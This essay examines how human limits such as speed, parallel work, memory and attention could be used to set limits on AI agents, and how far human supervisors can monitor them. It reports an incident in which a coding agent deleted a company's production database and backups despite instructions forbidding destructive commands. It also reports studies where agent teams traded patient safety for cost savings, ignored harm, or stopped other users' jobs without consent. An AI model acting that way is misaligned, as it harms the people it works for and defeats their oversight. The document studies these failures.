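# Which human limits tools relax, and how to set limits on AI agents by them

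## Using human abilities to set limits on software agents

A software agent is a computer program that pursues a goal by taking actions in some environment, such as a file system, a web browser or a company's database. Most agents now in use run on a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to follow written instructions and produce text or code. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for such agents, defines them as programs that keep track of their state from one interaction to the next, plan several steps ahead, call on other software to carry out the plan, and can act without a person approving each step. Researchers usually call that other software the agent's tools, as in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). The things people use at work are also called tools, and people and agents often use the same programs.

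An agent's tools determine which actions it can take. In an example from *How are AI agents used?* (2026), ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a tool that gives it access. How far an agent goes before checking with someone depends instead on how its owner has configured it. Alexa and Siri ask for input at most steps, while a coding agent such as Claude Code can take many steps from one instruction. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out five degrees of autonomy and notes that most agents fall short of the highest, so few operate with no human involvement.

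A script is a short program that repeats an action a person has specified in advance. *OntoLogX* (2025) distinguishes scripts from agents by the script's rigid workflow and the agent's capacity to adjust to what it meets. A script that changes "St" to "Street" in a list of addresses will do so in every record, including the one for St Albans. An agent might leave St Albans alone, but it might also make a different mistake that nobody specified.

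The main reason to hold a software agent to human limits is that the people around it have human limits themselves. If an agent works at roughly the pace and scale of a colleague, they can follow what it is doing, roughly predict what it will do next, and stop it before an error spreads. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent called Cursor, running on the model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The founder, Jer Crane, was monitoring the agent at the time and could do nothing about it, according to the accountancy body ICAEW.

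The case supports human limits less than it first seems to. The agent deleted everything with a single call to the company's cloud provider, so a cap on actions per minute would not have stopped it, and a person with the same access could have sent the same call. A compulsory pause before the call might have helped, but something outside the agent would have had to enforce it, because the agent sent the call despite instructions prohibiting destructive commands that the user had not requested.

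Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models compares Claude with a human employee who finds apparent evidence of fraud. Claude often has less context than the employee would, cannot always verify claims or consult colleagues, and operates at such a scale that one error may recur across many conversations. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to keep a strong preference for conventional, expected behaviour, and to comply with a genuine request from the company to pause or stop. This approach is meant to make Claude predictable through its conduct, without using human speed or memory as a limit.

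*Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2020) argues for limiting the abilities themselves. It proposes restricting an AI's storage, working memory and operations per second, and adding artificial delays, so that its capabilities could not exceed human ones by several orders of magnitude. The paper is about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with the full range of human intellectual abilities, and some of its numbers make little sense for an office agent. It also notes that for many tasks nobody has collected standard data on human limits, which makes limits hard to set for either kind of system.

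### Five abilities, and attention

Speed here means throughput, measured in actions completed per minute. Anyone who writes such a limit has to define what counts as one action. The PocketOS deletion could count as one action, because it was a single call, or as one action for each record in the database.

Parallelism is the number of tasks in progress at once. It can vary while speed stays the same, since a worker who finishes sixty forms an hour may have one open at a time, or twenty with most waiting for a reply.

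Memory covers two quantities, working memory and recall. Working memory is the few items a person can hold in mind at once, measured in items held. Recall is retrieving information encountered earlier, from one's own memory or from a store such as a notebook or database, measured in records recalled.

Reaction time is the delay between an event and the response to it, measured in milliseconds. It matters most when something has to be stopped. An agent that works slowly may still respond to a price change or an error message before anyone else notices it.

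Judgement is deciding what should be done when no rule set in advance settles the case. It has no agreed unit of measurement. One can count errors where a correct answer exists, or measure how often decisions match those of experienced people, but experienced people tend to disagree with each other about the cases that most need judgement.

All five require attention, a person's limited capacity to follow and check what is happening. This limit causes much of the slowness of human work. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) described a person doing demanding mental work as essentially a "one-channel computer", able to attend to one problem at a time. People can combine activities they have overlearned, but even then they may be switching rapidly between them. The only remedy Fitts and colleagues could offer was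 to put more people on the job.

They were also pessimistic about people as monitors. During long inactive stretches, people grow bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. To take over in an emergency, a person needs to understand what is happening and what happened just before, and a bored monitor doesn't. They preferred to have machines monitor people, though they granted that people did monitor electrical substations and listed the whole claim among the hypotheses that still needed testing. If they were even partly right, the argument for human limits has a gap, because people may not be following an agent even when it is slowed to a pace they could follow.

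### Which human?

A limit "at human level" is ambiguous until its author names a reference human, the real or imagined person whose abilities set the limit. An unaided human works by hand, without scripts, search, notes or decision aids. In the cases that matter here, even the unaided human has a computer, because digital records can't be edited without one. A tool-assisted human uses a set of tools that needs to be stated each time, because a person with administrator access to a database can do a very different amount of damage in a minute than a person with a spreadsheet.

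Limiting a software agent to what a person can do without tools is very strict. Trazzi and Yampolskiy, for example, consider more than 10 Gb of storage unsafe for an artificial general intelligence because it could then keep an offline copy of Wikipedia, which any clerk with a browser can already read. An agent limited to unaided recall could not look up a postcode, so an employer would have little reason to use it.

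A limit based on what a human can do with tools is too loose. A person with a script can alter every row of a database with one command, so holding an agent to that person's speed hardly restricts it.

A person with a modest set of tools is a problematic middle standard for setting an agent's limits, because tools do not loosen every human limit equally. A script multiplies the actions a person can take without increasing the attention each one gets. Notes and search greatly extend recall but leave working memory about the same. An automatic trigger can respond to an event within milliseconds, but the person who set it up still needs as long as before to understand what has happened.

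A person using a tool is fast only at repeating a decision already made. A clerk who runs a script over a customer list makes one decision beforehand, and the computer repeats it. An agent running at the same rate can make a new decision for every record. No person can decide that quickly, with or without a script, so a limit copied from the script's throughput would let the agent do so without anyone having considered whether it should. *How are AI agents used?* gives an example from finance, where agents can devise and execute new trading strategies faster and more cheaply than human operators can, and more adaptively than conventional trade-execution software.

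### The Fitts list

The practice of comparing people and machines one ability at a time goes back to the same 1951 report, which ten psychologists wrote for the Air Navigation Development Board, with Paul Fitts of Ohio State University as editor. The board, an American body planning future air traffic control equipment, needed to know which functions to automate. The psychologists considered arrangements ranging from fully automatic control to control by human operators with better displays and computers. To help choose between them, they listed 11 respects in which people or machines appeared to do better. The list became the usual starting point for research on function allocation, the division of work between people and machines. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) documents how it has kept that place despite heavy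 criticism.

Most of the 11 statements correspond to one of the five abilities, some more closely than others.

| Function | Better in 1951 | Corresponding ability |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | People | None |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | People | None |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | People | Judgement, in part |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | People | Memory (recall) |
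| Reasoning inductively | People | Judgement, in part |
| Exercising judgement | People | Judgement |
| Responding quickly to signals, and applying force smoothly | Machines | Reaction time |
| Doing repetitive, routine tasks | Machines | Speed |
| Storing information briefly, then erasing it | Machines | Memory (working memory) |
| Reasoning deductively, including computation | Machines | Speed, in part |
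| Doing many different things at once | Machines | Parallelism |

Fitts and colleagues used "speed" mainly to mean reaction time. They cited an experiment in which researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in flight, then let them see the instrument panel and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin moving the controls. Throughput falls under routine work, where Fitts and colleagues credited machines with faster, more uniform responses and fewer errors. Attention has no separate entry, although the chapter discusses alertness and monitoring at length.

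Judgement fits less neatly than the table suggests. The report's opening summary gives a slightly different list, with six entries on each side and "memory" in place of the chapter's "judgement". There is probably a reason for the difference, since the chapter attributes judgement largely to a person's ability to store a mass of experience and recall the relevant piece at the right time, as when a controller meets an emergency that resembles several earlier ones but matches none of them. If the chapter is right, limiting what an agent may recall also limits, to some degree, how well it can judge. Anyone who writes a separate limit for each ability, with separate evidence for each, has to account for this connection.

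The list also served a different purpose from the one here. It was meant for designers dividing up work, who would treat a machine's advantage as a reason to give it the job. Human limits on an agent, by contrast, will reduce its performance most where its advantage over a person is greatest.

Fitts and colleagues compared people only with "present-day machines" and warned that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future." Parts of their list are now out of date. In 1951 people were better than machines at selective recall from a large store, but a search engine now does it in a fraction of a second. Unaided human abilities have hardly changed since then, so a limit based on them will keep its meaning. A limit based on a tool-assisted human loosens whenever the tools improve, unless whoever writes it specifies which tools are included and as of what date.

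### A clerk with 10,000 records

Suppose a clerk must correct 10,000 customer records, and each correction takes one minute by hand. The clerk could instead write a script that specifies the correction once and applies it to every record. Or the clerk could give the job to an agent, which would open each record, read it and choose a correction.

Whoever sets limits for that agent must choose a maximum number of records per minute, and the clerk's own rate is very different with the script than without it. They must also decide how many records the agent may have open at once, what it may carry over from one customer's record to the next, how quickly it must halt when the clerk notices something wrong, and which corrections it should leave to the clerk.

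## Speed and parallel work, with and without scripts

A clerk who corrects one record a minute spends most of that minute reading the record and deciding what is wrong with it, and only a few seconds typing. Anyone setting a speed limit for an agent doing the same job therefore needs to know how fast people can take in information and choose between options. Psychologists have been measuring that for most of a century.

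### How fast people decide

Zheng and Meister (2024) collected these measurements in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* and concluded that people process about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so 10 bits are enough to pick one option out of 1,024. The estimate counts only differences that matter to the task, so it ignores a typist's blinks and slight variations in how hard they hit the keys.

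Typing shows how the calculation works. An advanced typist produces 120 words a minute, or two words a second, and at five characters a word that makes ten keystrokes a second. If the typist uses 32 keys, each keystroke might seem to carry five bits, for a total of 50 bits a second. That is far too high, because English is predictable. Anyone who has read "the next let" can guess the "ter", and typing letters that the reader could have guessed involves very little choice. English text carries only about one bit per character, which gives:

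2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Typists do seem to depend on this predictability, since they slow down sharply when they have to copy random characters.

Tasks without typing give similar results. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded look at it first, and a recent record holder needed about 5.5 seconds to take in one of roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, or 11.8 bits a second. A memory champion memorized the order of a shuffled pack of cards at 17.7 bits a second. Zheng and Meister also list some higher figures, including 28 to 45 for reading and 39 for speech. Part of the spread comes from how researchers count. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) gives a much lower figure for English conversation, about 13 bits a second, because it allows for what a listener can predict from context. The safest reading of "about 10" is somewhere between 5 and 50.

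The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the figure leaves out the unconscious control of movement. They argue that this control engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of the information a person processes (described in Xie and Alanwar, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, 2026). But Sauerbrei accepts the low figure for conscious tasks, and told The New York Times (2024) that the argument there was "pretty airtight". Correcting records is a conscious task, so the objection changes little for the clerk, though it would matter more for an agent that moves a robot arm.

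The objection is also a useful reminder that people act faster than they decide. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes a skilled cube solver who makes only a few choices a second, such as which face to turn next. Practised movements, the sense of touch and the cube's mechanism handle the rest, so the solver's fingers do much that the solver never separately chooses. A script does the same outside the body, carrying out many actions that whoever runs it never separately chooses.

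Even so, 10 bits a second would make a poor speed limit for an office agent. It would allow ten yes-or-no decisions every second, far more than anyone makes when correcting customer records. The measured tasks are mostly well-practised ones with a clear right answer, and Zheng and Meister note that people need the full rate only in worst-case situations. Xie and Alanwar put adult reading speed for non-fiction at 238 words a minute, so a clerk needs about 13 seconds just to read a 50-word record. Timing a few clerks at the actual job would give a better limit than any general figure for the human mind.

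According to Zheng and Meister, programs can play the fast strategy game StarCraft against people in tournaments only if someone limits them to a rate of actions that a human could sustain. A limit on actions makes sense in a game where both sides act through the same controls, but less sense in an office, where one action might be a keystroke or might start a script.

### One decision at a time

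People can have many tasks open, but they seem to make decisions about them one at a time. Psychologists test this by giving someone two quick tasks in close succession, such as pressing a key to report whether a tone is high or low, then another to report the colour of a light. The second response is delayed, and the delay is longer when the two signals are closer together. This delay is called the psychological refractory period.

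The usual explanation divides each task into perceiving the signal, choosing a response and making the movement. *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking* explains that perception and movement can mostly overlap with another task, but choosing cannot. Suppose perceiving takes 100 milliseconds, choosing 200 and moving 100, so either task alone takes 400. If both signals arrive together, the person perceives both within 100 milliseconds and finishes choosing the first response at 300. The second choice can begin only then, so the second response comes at 600 milliseconds. If the second signal arrives 200 milliseconds after the first, the second choice can begin as soon as that signal is perceived.

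In experiments, the delay is several hundred milliseconds, according to *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance*. Researchers disagree about its cause. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* contrasts a prominent model, in which the mind's structure allows only one choice at a time, with accounts in which people do the tasks in turn as a strategy. If the delay comes from a strategy, training might loosen the limit somewhat.

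For a clerk whose tasks take a minute each, having to make decisions one at a time matters much more than a delay of a few hundred milliseconds. Slower thinking seems to have the same limit, since even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. A player who could weigh them all at once would have a large advantage.

A clerk with twenty forms open is waiting for someone's reply on most of them, and decides about whichever one is ready. An agent with twenty forms open may be twenty copies of a program that its owner has started, each deciding about its own form at the same moment. If the owner copies the clerk's limit of twenty open tasks, the agent can make twenty decisions at once where the clerk could make one.

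### Watching several things, or one thing for a long time

People can follow more than one thing at a time, within limits. In the standard experiment, identical objects move around a screen and the viewer has to track some of them. Early research put the limit at four objects. Later experiments found that the limit depends on speed, and that people can follow eight or nine slow objects but perhaps only one very fast one.

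In *Object speed and distractor number affect performance but not attentional allocation*, Adamian, Akalan and Andersen (2026) had 17 people track four of eight discs for four seconds at a time. People picked out all four on 97% of trials at the lowest speed, 90% at the middle speed and 82% at the highest. The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp to measure how much more strongly the brain responded to the tracked discs than to the others. In earlier work from the same laboratory, this difference shrank as people tracked more objects. In the 2026 study, it did not shrink when the discs moved faster, even though people made more mistakes. Tracking more objects therefore seems to reduce the attention each one gets, while higher speed makes tracking harder without reducing it.

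It would be a mistake to turn this into a rule that nobody should supervise more than four agents, because someone following a coding agent has to understand what it is doing and why, which tracking a moving disc doesn't require. But some trade-off between speed and number probably carries over. A supervisor may be able to keep up with six slow agents or two fast ones, so limits on speed and parallelism can each look reasonable alone but be unreasonable together.

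Even a single slow task becomes hard to watch if little happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch for rare signals over long periods and found that they reliably missed more of them after the first half hour. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. The decline usually sets in within 20 to 35 minutes, and half of it occurs in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*.

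Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, performance declined much less in people who had a 30-second interruption every five minutes than in people who had none.

The cause is still in dispute. Watchers may get worse at telling signals from background, or more reluctant to report a signal they aren't sure about. They may also stop looking for a while, and Klein and Feltmate point out that this would be hard to distinguish in the data from a mixture of the other two.

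The decline is one of the better-established findings in the field, and it supports Fitts and colleagues' doubts about human monitors. It weakens the case for slowing an agent so that a colleague can watch it, because the colleague will watch well for only perhaps half an hour. After that, regular interruptions and feedback would probably help more than a slower agent.

### What a script changes

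Correcting the clerk's 10,000 records by hand takes 10,000 minutes, or about 167 hours, and each record gets 60 seconds of attention. Suppose the clerk instead spends two hours writing and testing a script that corrects 50 records a second, then 100 minutes checking a random sample of 100 records. The clerk's work then totals 13,200 seconds, an average of about 1.3 seconds of attention per record.

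An agent could do the job at the same rate if its owner ran enough copies. Suppose the clerk needs 20 minutes to write the agent's instructions and then makes the same checks.

| | By hand | With a script | With an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to change all the records | 167 hours | 3 min 20 s | 3 min 20 s |
| Clerk's attention in total | 167 hours | 3 h 40 min | 2 hours |
| Clerk's attention per record | 60 s | 1.3 s | 0.7 s |
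| Records the clerk has read | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Who decides on each correction | The clerk, each time | The clerk, once in advance | The agent, each time |

The script changes records 3,000 times as fast as the clerk could by hand, though the clerk still makes decisions at the same speed. The whole job takes about one forty-fifth as much attention, but only because the clerk no longer looks at 99% of the records.

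No one could keep up by watching, either. At 50 words per record, 50 records a second is 2,500 words a second, about 630 times normal reading speed.

Checking a random sample estimates the error rate equally well whether a script, an agent or a person made the corrections. If 3% of the corrections were wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A clerk who finds none can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 300 of the 10,000 records are wrong.

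If the clerk finds that the script has turned St Albans into Street Albans, they can read the script, see why, and search for every other address with the same problem. An agent's mistake may have no such pattern. The agent may have misread one unusual record, and the clerk then learns little about where the other mistakes are. Reading the agent's instructions won't help much either, because they don't determine what it did in each case.

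This is another reason not to copy the agent's limit from the script. Basing it on the clerk's manual speed would be safer, but the agent would then have to run day and night for a week to finish.

A more useful limit starts from the time available for checking. If the clerk can spend two hours a day on checks, at a minute each, he or she can check 120 records. An employer who wants one in ten corrections checked should let the agent make no more than 1,200 a day, and the job takes a little over eight days. If one in a hundred is enough, the agent may make 12,000 a day and can finish in one day. The employer still has to decide how much checking the work deserves, but the speed limit follows from that decision and the clerk's available time, which can be measured.

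### How many agents one person can supervise

Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists who studied how people control robots, used the term fan-out for the number of machines that one person can supervise. It depends on how long a machine can run unattended, *U*, and how long each intervention takes, *I*. Each machine needs *I* minutes of attention in every *U* + *I* minutes, so a person who does nothing else can look after this many:

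fan-out = (*U* + *I*) / *I* = 1 + *U* / *I*

If a coding agent works for 20 minutes on an instruction, and a developer then needs five minutes to read the result and write the next instruction, the fan-out is 1 + 20/5, or five agents. By the time the developer has dealt with the other four, the first has finished again.

Suppose a new model does the same work in five minutes, and its results take as long to review as before. The fan-out falls to two. The developer still reviews twelve results an hour, and any further agents sit idle. Faster agents each produce more work, but only shorter reviews can increase the number of results a person reviews in an hour. Larger results would increase the amount of work reviewed if they took no longer to review, but reading twice as much code usually takes more time.

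Five is also optimistic. The developer has to remember what each agent was doing, and if that adds two minutes to every intervention, the fan-out drops to 3.9, which in practice means three agents. The formula assumes that the agents finish in turn, but when two need help at once, one has to wait, much like the second decision in the laboratory. It also assumes that the developer never takes a break, which the research on vigilance gives good reason to doubt.

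*U* is the hardest quantity to measure. It should be how long the agent can run before doing something its owner would object to. The time until the agent stops and asks for something is a poor substitute, because an agent can do harm without asking, as the one at PocketOS did when it deleted the company's database in nine seconds.

Developers in 2026 reported running from two to a dozen coding agents at a time. By the formula, if each run takes 20 minutes, a developer who keeps two agents busy can give each result 20 minutes of attention, while one who keeps a dozen busy has less than two minutes for each. Both reports may be accurate, since the number of agents running is little evidence of how closely anyone was following them. Controlled experiments that vary the number of agents and count the errors people miss would be much better evidence.

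### What happened when AI raised output

Software companies record how much code people submit and how much of it someone else checks, so their records are a good place to look for a limit on attention. Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can comment on before the change becomes part of the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company met the goal in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

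The researchers looked for signs that developers had gamed the target and found few. Pull requests grew larger, so developers had not reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The company did not assign AI tools at random, so some of the increase may have other causes. The researchers' main estimate of the gain within each developer's own work is lower, at 1.46 times.

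Human review did not keep up. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from one fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Human effort was steadier than these percentages make it look. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. Applied to those totals, the percentages mean that the number with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, slightly faster than the number of reviewers grew, while the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month in both periods, but approved roughly twice as many as before without writing anything. This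 is what one would expect if each reviewer had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention and the additional work was handled without it.

The study found no clear drop in quality. If careful human review had been catching many serious mistakes, its decline should have led to more reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, but the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after merging AI-written code. Perhaps the missing reviews had not been catching many mistakes, or perhaps automated reviewers caught them instead. The harm may also take longer to appear, and He and colleagues warn that reverts miss many defects, outages and later maintenance problems. On the evidence so far, though, this company would have given up a great deal of output by holding its agents to the pace of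 careful human review, for no clear benefit.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Limited human attention is an obvious possible cause, since people have to review, test and combine the changes before a release. But companies may also have had no reason to release software more often, and some of the extra activity may have produced code that nobody needed.

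Human reviewers seem to be giving each line of code less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. Human reviewers there now leave about half as many comments per thousand lines of code as in early 2024, before coding agents were common. The decline also affects code without detectable AI use, which is consistent with the idea that the volume of new code leaves reviewers less attention for all of it.

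The same study gives reasons for caution. People other than the author still review about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with AI use, but the gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with AI itself. For contributors the study calls fleet operators, a label that suggests people running many agents, the rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before they had agents to run.

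Automating the review does not necessarily save attention either. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that after software projects adopted GitHub's Copilot as a reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more comments on each. Contributors had responded to the new reviewer by submitting more. The surge was temporary for human contributors, but automated accounts kept submitting more and larger changes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, by contrast, automated review replaced some human review. Whether an automated checker relaxes the limit on attention seems to depend on how others respond to it and on how far people trust its verdicts, which is a matter of judgement.

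### When the agents work in parallel

Much of the case for limiting an agent's parallel work is that people can follow only so much of it. Copies of an agent don't share a refractory period, so an owner can start fifty copies of one model and the fiftieth will choose its response as quickly as the first. Recent experiments suggest that groups of agents also go wrong in ways that single agents do not, which would be a second reason for limits.

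*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single coding agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that catches at least 95% of cases and costs no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the 95% target meant treating at least 27 of them. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose how far to sacrifice one goal for the other.

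Teams chose savings over safety much more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team missed about 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis cases than the single agent did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and small for two weaker ones. But on another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, so more capable models do not reliably make worse teams.

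Much of the problem was what Srinivasan and colleagues call diffusion of responsibility. Each coder had one module to write and tended to stay within it. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program for harm, and when they did notice harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to someone else. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

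Those agents shared a goal. In an office, agents will often work for different people who want different things from the same budget or calendar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 scenarios, comparing a single coordinator acting for everyone with teams in which each user had their own agent. The teams did worse in all four settings tested.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, teams whose agents could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for a coordinator. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. As the number of Sonnet agents rose from 4 to 16, the share that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Agents using some other models instead acted too freely, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent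 3.9 to 7.1 times per run.

A limit on each agent's speed would not have prevented most of these problems. The idle agents were well within any speed limit, and an agent needs only one action to stop someone else's job. A limit on the number of agents would have helped more, but it may not be necessary. Adding a team lead improved the results at every team size. In a setting where the agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic, better instructions raised the teams' success rate with Opus 5 from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The instructions included not offering urgent patients an alternative in place of a same-day visit. Parallel agents can evidently do well when someone has decided in advance who is responsible for what and how to set priorities.

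Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same time, which a group of people would be less likely to do. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 agents running on GPT models chose between roads after receiving a tip about the route. When the researchers added a sentence warning that others might follow the tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the alternative nearly empty. Average travel time rose from 64 minutes to 95, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44.

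Twenty copies of an agent are therefore a poor substitute for twenty clerks on the 10,000 customer records. Some clerks will read an unusual abbreviation correctly and the others will mostly misread it in different ways, so a colleague comparing their work would notice the disagreement. Twenty copies of one model may all make the same mistake, which comparing their work would not reveal.

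## Memory, with and without notes and search

A colleague who compares twenty clerks' corrections has to hold at least two of them in mind at once, and people can't hold many more. Clerks also need long-term memory, which keeps facts for months or years, to know that Mill Lane is in the old part of town. They need prospective memory, which is remembering to do something later without being prompted, to phone a customer back at four o'clock. Notes, reminders and search engines help with some of these kinds of memory much more than others.

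### How much a person can hold in mind

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller observed that people can repeat seven items, plus or minus two, immediately after hearing them. He counted in chunks, which are groups a person already knows as a unit. The letters F, B and I are one chunk to anyone who has heard of the FBI and three to anyone who hasn't. Miller was cautious about the number and, according to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, asked whether it was more than a coincidence that people can also tell apart only six or seven categories when they judge things one at a time.

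Nelson Cowan later arrived at a lower figure. *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories* explains that the limit is about four items, plus or minus one, when experimenters prevent people from grouping items or drawing on long-term memory. The two figures are compatible, since someone who repeats a seven-digit phone number may be holding it as two or three groups. Four is the better estimate for unfamiliar material, such as the details of a customer the clerk has never dealt with.

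The limit may apply more to the links between items than to the items themselves. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people word lists of different lengths and then tested them on one word at a time. They made more mistakes on longer lists, nearly always by confusing the right word with another from the same list. Similarly, a clerk might remember two phone numbers correctly but mix up which customer each belongs to.

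### Writing it down

Morrison and Richmond (2020), in *Offloading items from memory*, read out between 2 and 10 letters to 114 students, who had to repeat them in order. In half the trials, the students could use pen and paper. Writing made no difference with four letters but helped considerably with six, eight and ten, which is roughly what Cowan's figure would predict. With two letters, students did slightly worse when they wrote than when they relied on memory.

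With the list on paper, the student only has to remember the letter they are reading or writing. People still make mistakes, and in an earlier version of the experiment, about two-thirds of the errors on written trials came from letters people miscopied or left out.

Psychologists call this cognitive offloading, moving mental work to something outside the head. Its drawback appears later. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) reports three experiments with 172 people in each. People copied an arrangement of everyday objects from one window to another on a tablet, but could see only one window at a time. They could memorise several objects before switching, or switch often and memorise little. In the first experiment, half of them had to wait two seconds each time they reopened the original, which discouraged them from looking back.

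People who could look back freely did so 3.6 times per arrangement, compared with 2.3 times for those who had to wait. They were just as accurate and finished faster, in 49 seconds rather than 55, excluding waiting time. But in a surprise memory test afterwards, they put 5.9 of 12 objects in the right place, compared with 7.1 for those who had to wait.

In the third experiment, the researchers made some people copy one object at a time, so they hardly had to memorise anything. Those who didn't know about the memory test later placed only 1.8 of the 12 objects correctly. Those who knew placed 4.2, close to the 4.7 and 5.2 of people who had copied as they liked. So looking things up doesn't prevent learning if the person means to learn. But learning takes extra time. People who expected a test spent 45 seconds on each arrangement, compared with 35 for those who didn't, and a clerk who is paid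 by the record has little reason to spend the extra ten seconds.

### Remembering to do something later

Forgotten intentions make up 50–70% of the memory failures that people record in diaries, according to Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022), in *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*. Reminders help a great deal in the task that Gilbert and colleagues use most, where people drag numbered circles off a screen in order and have to remember to drag a few of them to a different side. People get about 50–60% of these few right from memory, and 90–100% right if they may move a circle towards its side in advance as a reminder.

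Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, write that cognitive offloading can cut memory errors by a factor of ten or more. In their first experiment, people without extra training got 65% right from memory and 97% with reminders, so errors fell nearly twelvefold, from 35% to 3%. This slightly overstates the benefit, because the researchers excluded anyone who scored below 70% with reminders.

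The improvement looks smaller outside the laboratory. In *Between Alarms and Scheduling*, Silva, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) asked 152 students to send an email two days later at 7 p.m. Only 37% of those relying on memory sent it within 15 minutes of that time, against 84% of those who had set a reminder, a fourfold cut in failures. A third group scheduled the email in advance, and 92% of their messages went out on time. These students no longer had to remember anything, but their emails would have gone out even if the reason for sending them had disappeared.

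People who trust a reminder seem to stop thinking about the task. In *Let it go*, Dupre and Ball (2026) had 320 students sort words from non-words while waiting for certain target words that called for a special response. After one round with working reminders, some students were told that the reminders were certain to appear again. When asked at intervals what was on their minds, these students mentioned the coming task about 15% of the time, compared with about 40% for students who never had reminders.

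When the reminders appeared, students responded correctly to 76% of the targets, compared with 24% for students without reminders. When the researchers withheld the promised reminders, accuracy fell to 15%, compared with 29% for a group that had never had them. Dupre and Ball call this difference suggestive because the statistical evidence for it is weak. If it holds up, a person who loses a trusted tool temporarily does worse than an unaided person, so a limit based on tool-assisted people should also cover what happens when the tools fail.

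### What search leaves to the person

Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner made the best-known claim about search engines and memory in *Science* in 2011. In some of their experiments, people remembered trivia statements less well if they expected to look them up later, though they were better at remembering where to find the statements. In another, people who had just answered hard trivia questions were slower to name the colour of words such as "Google", as if the questions had made them think of the internet.

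The experiment with the coloured words has not replicated. A large project in 2018 repeated it with 234 people and found no effect. Sparrow objected that the project had changed the design, for instance by repeating words and using outdated computer terms. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions*, addressed these objections and still found no effect. The data from 89 people were about five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

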